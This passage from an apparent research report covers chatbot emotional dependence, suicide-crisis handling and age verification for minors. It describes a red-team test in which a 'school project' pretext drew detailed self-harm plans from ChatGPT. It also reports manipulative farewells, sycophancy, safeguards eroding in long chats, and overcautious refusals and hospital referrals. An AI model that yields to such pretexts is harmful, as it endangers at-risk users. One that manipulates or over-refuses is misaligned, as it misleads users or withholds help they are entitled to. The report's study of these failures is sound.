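The effects of design were tiny, at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Average dependence was only 1.45 after the first week, so it had little room to fall. People given a voice chatbot also chatted for longer, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 with text. If voice itself makes people talk more, adjusting for time spent chatting removes part of its effect, and the table may make voice look better than it is.

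The evidence in the last column is correlational, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. It shows only that people who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. A participant whose partner left in the second week, for example, might feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and the data would then link the two even if the chatbot had done her no harm. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't solve this, because the breakup came later.

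The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare versions of ChatGPT but can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole sample, but holidays or the season could have caused either change.

Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, those given impersonal prompts were more dependent. But Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics increased reliance by almost 9 points out of 100. The results may differ because the two trials compared personal topics with different alternatives and used different questions. A rule aimed only at intimate conversations could miss people who depend on a chatbot for other things.

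*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial alongside an analysis of ordinary use. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability or dependence, without any person reading them. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Only a minority saw ChatGPT as a friend, even among the heaviest users. The heaviest users were slightly more likely than others to see it that way and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality.

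In an early sample from the same project, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, text produced more emotional conversation. People who want an intimate talk may choose voice, so usage logs can overstate a feature's effect.

### Relief, loneliness and what happens when people stop

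AI companions can relieve loneliness in the short term. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after different activities in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. A session with an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. The companions appeared to help mainly because people felt heard, which mattered more than the chatbot's conversational skill. Participants underestimated how much a companion would help them, so some lonely people may be avoiding something that would comfort them.

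*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that questions people's beliefs about a breakup. Seven days after a single session, its users were less distressed than people who had only filled in assessments. Some participants disliked the chatbot's directness and others valued it. Because the comparison group got no help, the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's method from the effect of simply having somewhere to talk.

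Other evidence suggests that AI companions are not inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This result is an average, so a few people may still have become very attached to their companion.

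The benefits look weaker over longer periods. In the four-week British trial, the warmer versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect shrank from session to session. By the end, warmth had made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the gap was very small (0.06 standard deviations).

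Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services with a browser extension (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the study, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

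Most of these participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, and such requests can turn into conversations. The researchers therefore suspect that assistants displace human contact even when people aren't seeking company from them. Their explanation is plausible, but participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group earned $80 for complying while the others earned less than $6. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

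Surveys of companion users are consistent with chatbots displacing time with people, but can't establish it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower wellbeing among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, especially if they used them intensively. In the year-long follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, people who remained closely involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower wellbeing. But the follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't rule out that unhappy people withdrew from their friends first and then turned to a chatbot.

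The good and bad results can both be true, because a conversation with a chatbot may comfort someone in the moment while the habit gradually replaces small occasions for talking to people. The comfort probably matters more to someone who is housebound, and the lost contact to someone with friends nearby. These trials mostly recruited ordinary adults, so they can't confirm that guess.

### When a companion changes or disappears

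A provider can change or withdraw a companion overnight, and some users then grieve. Replika users grieved when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports experiments on how people react when an update makes a companion colder. Users felt that the companion had become someone else, and they mourned the old one. An option to restore the original personality softened the reaction, but the average mourning score was still 39, compared with 16 when the companion did not change.

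General-purpose assistants can provoke the same reaction. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, calling its successors cold and robotic, and the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI then announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o in February 2026. In posts collected for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users described losing a friend. One felt that their companion, Rui, no longer existed on any other model.

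*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted some 57,400 protest posts into themes. About 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance. Others complained about short notice, the pace of the withdrawal or the lack of a ready replacement. The posts come from people who cared enough to protest, so they don't show how common such grief is. Grief also doesn't prove that a relationship was unhealthy, since people mourn pets and closed cafés too.

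GPT-4o was also the model that OpenAI had to make less flattering. Keeping an overly agreeable model may harm some users, but removing it hurts those who have grown attached to it. Longer notice and a gradual transition seem sensible, but the only remedy the Replika experiments tested was letting users return to the earlier version. The experiments also suggest that it is better to avoid abrupt changes of personality.

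### Which remedies researchers have tested

Letting users leave easily has the clearest experimental support. Flourish shows that a companion app can do this. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a plain farewell let people leave within seconds, while every manipulative reply kept them longer without increasing their enjoyment. The experiment doesn't show that easy exit prevents dependence, but the change is easy to make, and it is hard to see what users would lose.

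Researchers have also tested a less human-like style, with mixed results. In the British trial, colder models led to less attachment, and participants rated them just as helpful and liked them more as the weeks passed. But the colder models did not improve wellbeing, and nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the engaging voice was associated with slightly less dependence than text, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less than heavy users of text. A provider that simply makes its chatbot colder may therefore disappoint people when they most need support. Keeping a chatbot kind but stopping it from claiming human feelings or a human past seems better, but neither trial tested that combination.

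Time limits have only indirect support. Zhao and colleagues tested two weeks without AI, which is very different from a cap of an hour a day, and people who had spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from stopping. The MIT and OpenAI trial found a link between heavy use and loneliness, but nobody was assigned to use the chatbot less, so the link can't show whether limits help. A cap might prompt some people to call a friend, but it might also leave a lonely person with nobody to talk to late at night.

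Break reminders have even less evidence behind them. None of the trials above included one, so the two- and three-hour reminders that some laws now require rest on the assumption that an interruption gets people to stop. They may also miss many of their intended users. The young adults in Milton's survey who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, but their sessions did not clearly differ in length. Someone who opens an app for five minutes at a time, thirty times a day, would never see a two-hour reminder. Providers could test reminders fairly easily by showing them to a random half of consenting adult users, then comparing both groups' loneliness and time with other people a few months later.

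## How chatbots respond when a user may harm themselves

Crisis response is what a chatbot and its provider do when a user shows signs of suicide risk, self-harm or other immediate danger. Emotional dependence builds up over weeks, which gives a provider time to notice it, but someone thinking of suicide may need help the same night. The response involves up to five steps: recognizing the risk, choosing a reply, referring the user to a helpline, passing the case to human reviewers, and alerting someone who can reach the user.

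OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this comes to 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that all these estimates could change materially, because such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can have a large effect.

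### From a message to an alert

A provider can use both the chatbot's own model and a separate filter to look for risk. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Ash, a mental health support app whose maker employs most of the researchers. A fast filter flags messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model rechecks them to remove false alarms. If the recheck confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The chatbot itself can also recommend a helpline, such as 988, the American suicide and crisis line.

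ChatGPT can also alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, within an hour if possible. If they agree that the user may be in serious danger, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, with no details of the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts. OpenAI doesn't call emergency services as part of this process, but ChatGPT encourages the user to contact them.

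### Why systems miss the risk

People often disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly. One user of the chatbot Ash had a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and how close it was. Ash's filter missed later messages written only in the code, but its model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. General-purpose models also have trouble with indirect messages. In *Introducing CARE*, the app maker Rosebud tested 28 models on five messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts, and all but Gemini 3 failed at least one critical test. A year later, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 had no critical failures in 50 replies. Five messages are too few to rank the models, but the failures show that the problem persists.

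A user can also present a dangerous request as harmless. Some people really are writing a novel or preparing a talk on suicide prevention, and a model often cannot verify what they say. *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually gave warnings, but then supplied detailed and dangerous plans once the researchers said the plans were for a presentation or school project.

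Stamatis and colleagues repeated this test on newer models. When they added that a request about suicide or self-harm was for a presentation, the share of harmful replies rose from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1, hardly changed for GPT-5 (12% to 13%) and fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. For eating disorders, the same claim raised GPT-5.1's rate from 58% to 83%. The false excuse no longer reliably leads to more harmful replies, but several of the models gave such replies fairly often without it. The team tested the models directly rather than through the ChatGPT app, whose safeguards might have caught some of these replies.

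Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI told O'Brien and Ortutay in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long interactions. Two months later it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The danger in a request may also become clear only when it is read alongside a warning sign from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a specially trained model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

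OpenAI says these and related changes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It gave no starting rates, so outsiders can't work out how many unsafe replies remain. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent request as a possible risk, although OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats.

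In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), trained testers tried to provoke failures in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Eighteen of the conversations contained at least one failure, most often sycophancy. Clinicians who were asked to mark where shorter conversations went wrong agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so it is hard to tell when a safeguard begins to fail.

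### How many alerts would be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Its sensitivity is the share of people at risk it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of everyone else it flags. A language model searched 20,000 Ash conversations for possible cases of suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's filter had flagged 456 of these, and clinicians confirmed another 80 that it had missed. If all 456 were genuine, the filter caught 85% of the known cases, which is a rough estimate of its sensitivity.

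If a filter with that sensitivity monitored ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it would flag 1.02 million of the 1.2 million who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and miss the other 180,000. If it also flagged 1% of the remaining 798.8 million users, it would raise almost 8 million false alerts, or 89% of all alerts. The table shows how the results change under different assumed false-positive rates.

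| Assumed false-positive rate | Correct alerts per week | False alerts per week | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 million | 7.99 million | 89% |
| 0.1% | 1.02 million | 0.80 million | 44% |
| 0.01% | 1.02 million | 0.08 million | 7% |

A rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic. If a filter wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 1% of the people who send 100 messages in a week. With the same 1% rate, a much smaller share of alerts, about 30%, would be false in an app like Ash, where about 2.7% of conversations showed signs of risk. The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's own detection methods, and any error in it would also affect the calculation based on it.

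Reviewing 9 million alerts a week at five minutes each would take nearly 19,000 full-time staff. A provider can set a stricter threshold to reduce the number of alerts, but it will then miss more people. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a sensitivity of 50% would raise about 680,000 alerts a week and miss 600,000 people who had shown explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases.

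The right threshold for acting on signs of risk depends on the action. A novelist who sees a helpline number she doesn't need loses a few seconds, but a mistaken message to her brother could frighten him and reveal something private. Providers can therefore show helplines freely, but they need much stronger evidence before alerting other people. Human review can prevent many mistaken alerts, but it also means strangers read the private conversations of people who were never in danger.

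### What tests of chatbots' replies have found

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND published an early test in August 2025. Clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question 100 times to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the least dangerous questions, and none of the three chatbots directly answered any of the most dangerous ones, HealthDay reported. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the three intermediate levels. Gemini's odds of answering directly were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. It often declined to give even basic statistics, and McBain told O'Brien and Ortutay that Google might have "gone overboard".

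The study counted direct answers but didn't rate their quality, and a direct answer isn't always a bad sign. One of the medium-risk questions came from someone who had suicidal thoughts and wanted advice, and refusing to engage with that person could do harm. The researchers also asked single questions, so they couldn't observe longer conversations.

Stamatis and colleagues later put the same 30 questions to newer models. GPT-5 directly answered 62% of medium-risk questions, 34% of high-risk ones and none of the most dangerous. GPT-5.1 answered 79% of high-risk questions and 14% of the most dangerous, though a single question accounted for most of the latter. GPT-5.2 answered 56% of high-risk questions, so newer versions are not always more careful. The app Ash directly answered no high-risk questions, which its makers present as a success. But it also answered only 5% of the very low-risk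 ones, so it distinguishes poorly between a student and someone in danger.

Models are often better at recognizing good replies than at writing them. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) tested how well ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged possible responses to people with suicidal thoughts. Two of the three came close to or outperformed mental health professionals. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) reproduces a scale that indicates what experts look for. The worst replies encourage suicide, dismiss the person's distress or give unsafe information. Better ones acknowledge the person's feelings and encourage them to seek help. The best also address the immediate danger and offer resources that suit the user's age and location.

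The most detailed test of current models is DistressBench, from October 2026. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a model drafted a checklist of requirements for the reply, and the same experts reworded most of it and added many points. Three language models marked replies from 25 leading models against the checklists. On a sample, these judges agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%.

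| What a reply should do | Median model (%) | Best result by any model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Engage with compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Offer resources the user can act on | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| De-escalate | 46.0 | 74.6 |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3 | 84.6 |

Current models rarely say anything harmful when a user may harm themselves, and they usually recognize the crisis, but they are much weaker at acting on it. When a model met every requirement for recognizing the danger, it still missed at least one recommended resource or safety step 35.3% of the time. Rein's team examined 200 conversations with such omissions and found that 94.5% included some route to human help, though it was often generic or incomplete. Sometimes an earlier reply had mentioned a helpline and the last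 one didn't. The benchmark grades only the last reply, so it somewhat understates the help given in those cases.

The disclaimer score is the least informative, because the tool that drafted the checklists put a disclaimer into every one, whether or not a clinician would have. Long replies also have an advantage. The model that scored best on most of these measures had a median reply of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a simple correction for length moved it from first place to seventh. A person in distress may not read 747 words, so the highest-scoring reply may not be the most helpful.

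Scores hardly changed as the danger became more urgent. They were nearly the same for minors (70.7%) and adults (71.0%), but the checklists didn't test whether the suggested resources suited a child. The 25 models include some from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, but the conversations were in English and the checklists assumed American crisis services. The results therefore don't show whether the Chinese models recognize indirect expressions of despair in Chinese or direct users in China to a working helpline. Testing that would require messages written by Chinese-speaking clinicians and checklists based on local services.

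### Refusing, referring or staying in the conversation

Clinicians don't fully agree on what a good reply is. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, up from 77% for the previous version. But the clinicians OpenAI asked to rate replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The 91% score therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's standards, which some clinicians would have written differently.

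Few people dispute that a chatbot should refuse to explain how to harm oneself, but it is harder to decide whether it should also withdraw from the conversation. In DistressBench, one model withdrew to the extreme of returning no reply at all in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have counted all of these missing replies as successes.

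*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot gradually became less likely to invite users to keep talking over the course of a conversation. Forty-three American therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, to the open model OLMo 2. They then rated its 829 replies. The replies almost always expressed empathy and advised seeking help, but only 41% named a specific resource and only 14% invited the person to continue talking. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of such an invitation was about 5% if the disclosure came at the start of the conversation and 0.8% if it came in the seventh message. Since every message added a risk factor, the study can't separate the effect of growing danger from that of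 a longer conversation.

Judd and colleagues argue that this withdrawal is itself dangerous. They cite research showing that asking people about suicide doesn't give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts, and that treatments work better when they address suicide directly. Many people confide in a chatbot because it seems private and free of stigma, so a sudden withdrawal could confirm their fear of rejection. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and co-author of McBain's study, complained similarly to O'Brien and Ortutay, summing up the typical chatbot reply as "You should call the suicide hotline. Seeya."

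The opposing argument is that a chatbot can't keep anyone safe. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, says in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* doesn't settle whether a chatbot should continue the conversation. Of the six models it tested, only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited people to keep talking. Continuing might help someone feel supported until a human can respond, but stopping and firmly directing the person to human help might be more responsible.

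In the same conversation, a chatbot can refuse to give dangerous details, offer a helpline number, ask whether the person is safe right now and keep talking while they decide whether to call. This seems better than ending the conversation, because the user may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. But the evidence for discussing self-harm directly comes from conversations with trained humans. These tests of chatbots rate replies without following anyone afterwards, so they can't show whether people who keep talking to a chatbot are more or less likely to call for help.

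Chatbots can also recommend more care than a user needs. In one study of cases involving military veterans, GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every patient, regardless of how acute the risk was. The models in DistressBench also seem to differ from clinicians on how much help to suggest. When a model had left out a resource and researchers showed it a reply that included one, it usually preferred its own reply. In 39.4% of its explanations for such cases, it explicitly defended leaving the resource out. Rein and colleagues don't claim to know whether the models or the clinicians are right, and a detailed safety plan may be too much for someone who has only hinted at feeling low.

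### Whether to alert someone else

Mehrotra told O'Brien and Ortutay that a doctor who believes a patient is likely to attempt suicide has a duty to intervene, even if that means temporarily restricting the patient's liberty. Chatbots have no such duty, though some laws now require providers to have crisis protocols, and China's Interim Measures include a rule on contacting guardians. A doctor can also question the patient and arrange care, but a reviewer at an AI company has only the conversation and may be unable to tell whether the user, who may be in another country, is confessing something real or drafting a short story.

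Trusted Contact avoids some of this difficulty by letting users choose in advance who hears about a crisis. People in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues that they wanted such an option, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). But the feature helps only those who have set it up. When an NPR producer opened a new account in September 2026, ChatGPT didn't mention it, and when she asked about it, the first reply suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often think they are a burden on others, which may stop them from naming anyone.

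An automatic alert would reach more of these people, but it could also discourage them from speaking. Someone who expects an honest message to lead to a call to her parents may say nothing or move to a service with no safeguards. But strict confidentiality can leave everyone who might help unaware of the danger, as when one young woman told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she had hidden from her therapist. These studies do not reliably measure either effect, so nobody yet knows which would lead to more deaths.

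The objection is strongest when the family is part of the danger. A fifteen-year-old might tell a chatbot that he wants to die because his stepfather beats him. An alert to the home might bring his mother to him in time, but the stepfather might also learn from it that the boy has been talking. Even an alert that mentions only self-harm, with no transcript, could lead to an interrogation. A gay teenager whose parents don't know, or a wife whose controlling husband is her trusted contact, could face a similar risk.

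Providers could reduce this danger without giving up alerts. They could let a minor name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, and have reviewers check the conversation for signs of abuse before contacting a parent. If reviewers found any, they could contact a child protection service instead. Telling the user before an alert goes out, as ChatGPT does with Trusted Contact, lets them object or explain, though it might also prompt someone in immediate danger to stop talking. There is a good case for respecting a refusal from an adult who isn't in immediate danger. The case for seeking outside help is much stronger when death seems imminent, but an emergency service may be safer than the family.

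## How a service identifies minors and what it changes for them

Most protections for children, including alerts to parents, work only if the service has identified the user as a child. Chatbot providers long took users' word for their age. Since late 2025, Character.AI and OpenAI have tried to check or predict users' ages, and both now give users under 18 a different product.

### Why minors get separate treatment

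The case for treating minors differently from adults rests mainly on research about adolescence. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites known differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), the pediatrician Jenny Radesky argues that teenagers find feeling understood especially rewarding, so a chatbot that always agrees appeals to them more strongly.

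There is much less evidence about chatbots themselves. The main trials of emotional dependence recruited adults, and the surveys of children measure how many confide in chatbots but not how this affects them. Part of the argument comes from social media. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) lists Australia, Greece, France and Denmark among the countries that have introduced or planned minimum ages for using it. But a feed of other people's posts is quite different from a chatbot that converses with one user. It is reasonable to infer that a companion chatbot is riskier for a 14-year-old than for a 24-year-old, but nobody has reliably measured the difference.

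Another argument is that a child's wishes carry less weight than an adult's. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the harm, but it doesn't justify any particular restriction, and a restriction that suits a 13-year-old may insult a 17-year-old.

### Declared ages and identity documents

The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth. It reveals little about the user, and a teenager who answers honestly gets the protections at once. But the service can't measure how often the method fails, because it never learns who lied. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that Character.AI users could easily enter a fake age. Stricter restrictions also give minors more reason to lie about their age.

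To prove their age with an identity document, users typically photograph a passport or driver's license and take a selfie to show that it is theirs. A bank or government office that already knows the person can also confirm their age. Lueks and colleagues rate both methods as highly reliable, though they give no error rate. An adult can still complete the check for a child, and some people have no documents. German law, for example, requires an identity document only from the age of 16.

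Document checks expose a lot of personal information, since whoever checks the document usually sees everything on it. In a British poll that Lueks and colleagues cite, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would prove their own age to use social media. A cryptographic token would reveal much less. An issuer checks the person's age once, and their phone can then prove to any service that they are over 18 without giving a name. In an Australian survey, people were more comfortable with such tokens than with any other method.

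### Estimating age from a face

Facial estimation takes a selfie or short video and returns an estimated age or a pass or fail result. It works for people without documents, but it is least reliable close to the age limit. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, published for the Australian government in 2025, tested systems from seven providers, mostly on school students. With the limit set at 13, the systems wrongly passed 45% of 10-year-olds, 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds. They also wrongly blocked 24% of 13-year-olds, 10% of 14-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds.

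The trial's own results contradict the claim elsewhere in its report that systems reliably reject 11- and 12-year-olds at this limit. The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group that reanalyzed the data, concluded that no system in the trial met real-world requirements. The trial also found more false positives among people with darker skin. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) showed that simple changes of appearance can fool such models, more often for female faces than for male ones. The study tested research models rather than commercial services.

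The usual remedy is a buffer. A service with a limit of 18 might accept people whose estimated age is 21 or more, reject those below 15 and ask everyone in between for another proof. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) defines the false acceptance rate as:

P(estimated age ≥ 18 + margin, given that the true age is under 18)

In its test, this rate fell from 5.67% with no margin to 2.15% with a margin of 1.8 years. These figures look much better than the Australian ones, but the test included age limits of 5 and 60, so many of its minors were probably much younger than 18. The US standards institute NIST runs a stricter test called Challenge 25, in which people pass only if they look at least 25. The lowest false positive rate in one round of results was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy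 gains*. A service that used this rule would have to ask most 20-year-olds for a document.

Companies that sell these systems generally promise to delete the images. Users can't check whether they do, and unlike a password, a face can't be changed after a leak.

### Predicting age from behavior

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The model uses how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age they gave. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may also use the general topics they discuss. It assigns the user an age category, which can change later. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the teenage protections.

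The system mistook roughly 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, that would be 12 million children and teenagers. The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who objected to giving up private information to leave it.

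Some services can judge a user's age only from the conversation. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could identify minors from Chinese conversations that never stated an age. The best system found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it flagged were minors. Half of the test cases were minors, so it wrongly flagged about 6% of adults. With a simpler prompt, the same model found 88% of minors but wrongly flagged about 18% of adults. Fifty human readers got 73% right on a harder selection of 40 conversations. The conversations were synthetic, and real teenagers may give fewer clues or hide them.

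Predicting age from a user's activity works even when a child has borrowed someone else's document, and it can detect when a child takes over a parent's account. But it needs enough history, so it is weakest on new accounts. It also requires the provider to profile every user, including adults. In the Australian survey cited by Lueks and colleagues, only 16% of adults were comfortable with a service tracking their activity to guess their age.

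### Device signals and China's real-name accounts

A phone can also supply the user's age. A parent enters it when setting up a child's device, or the device checks it once. The operating system or app store then passes an age signal to each service, so the service doesn't need to see a document or a face. Lueks and colleagues rate parental controls as highly reliable with few side effects, but only if parents turn them on. In one survey, only about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's phones. A service would also receive an adult's age signal for a child using an old phone that still has an adult's settings.

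China links online accounts to real identities, usually through a mobile number that the phone company has registered to an identity card. Services that also ask for a name and identity number, as online games do, can check an exact birth date against official records. These services don't have to guess a user's age, but the record shows who registered the account, and a child may be using a grandparent's phone. Real-name registration also makes it harder for a teenager to tell a chatbot anonymously about his sexuality or a wish to die, because the authorities can trace the account to a person.

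### What a stricter cutoff costs

A service that estimates age has to choose a cutoff, and a stricter one catches more minors at the expense of more adults. Suppose that a service has 100 million minors and 900 million adults, which is close to ChatGPT's weekly total. A model gives each account a score that is higher the more adult its user seems, and the service treats everyone below the cutoff as a minor. Assume that each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width, and that the two averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. This is a little better than the simpler prompt in the Chinese test and a little worse than the best system. Then:

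share of minors missed = 1 − Φ(c)

share of adults restricted = Φ(c − 2.5)

Here c is the cutoff, in standard deviations above the minors' average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Cutoff (c) | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Share of restricted accounts that belong to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 20% (20 million) | 4.9% (44 million) | 35% |
| 1.17 | 12% (12 million) | 9.3% (83 million) | 49% |
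| 1.64 | 5% (5 million) | 19.6% (177 million) | 65% |
| 2.05 | 2% (2 million) | 32.8% (295 million) | 75% |

The second row matches the 12% error reported for ChatGPT, but the number of adults follows from the assumptions and isn't an estimate of OpenAI's real errors. Each further step restricts more adults for each additional minor it protects. Moving from the second row to the third protects 7 million more minors and restricts about 13 more adults for each of them. The next step restricts about 39 more adults for each additional minor. A better model would help more than any choice of cutoff. If the averages were 3.5 standard deviations apart, a service that missed 12% of minors would restrict only about 1% of adults.

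As with crisis alerts, the right cutoff depends on how much harm a mistake does. A few unwanted break reminders barely bother an adult, but losing a feature altogether or having to show identification to get it back is more serious. Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors can correct this by sending a selfie or identity document to the company Persona, which deletes the image within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or age estimate but not the image. When OpenAI announced the system, it admitted that this was "a privacy compromise for adults" but called it a worthy tradeoff, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

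### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2024 it tried to block sexual dialogue with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters, the app's main feature, by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and said it would gradually lower the limit, Fortune (2025) reported. It planned to let teenagers keep making videos, stories and streams with the characters.

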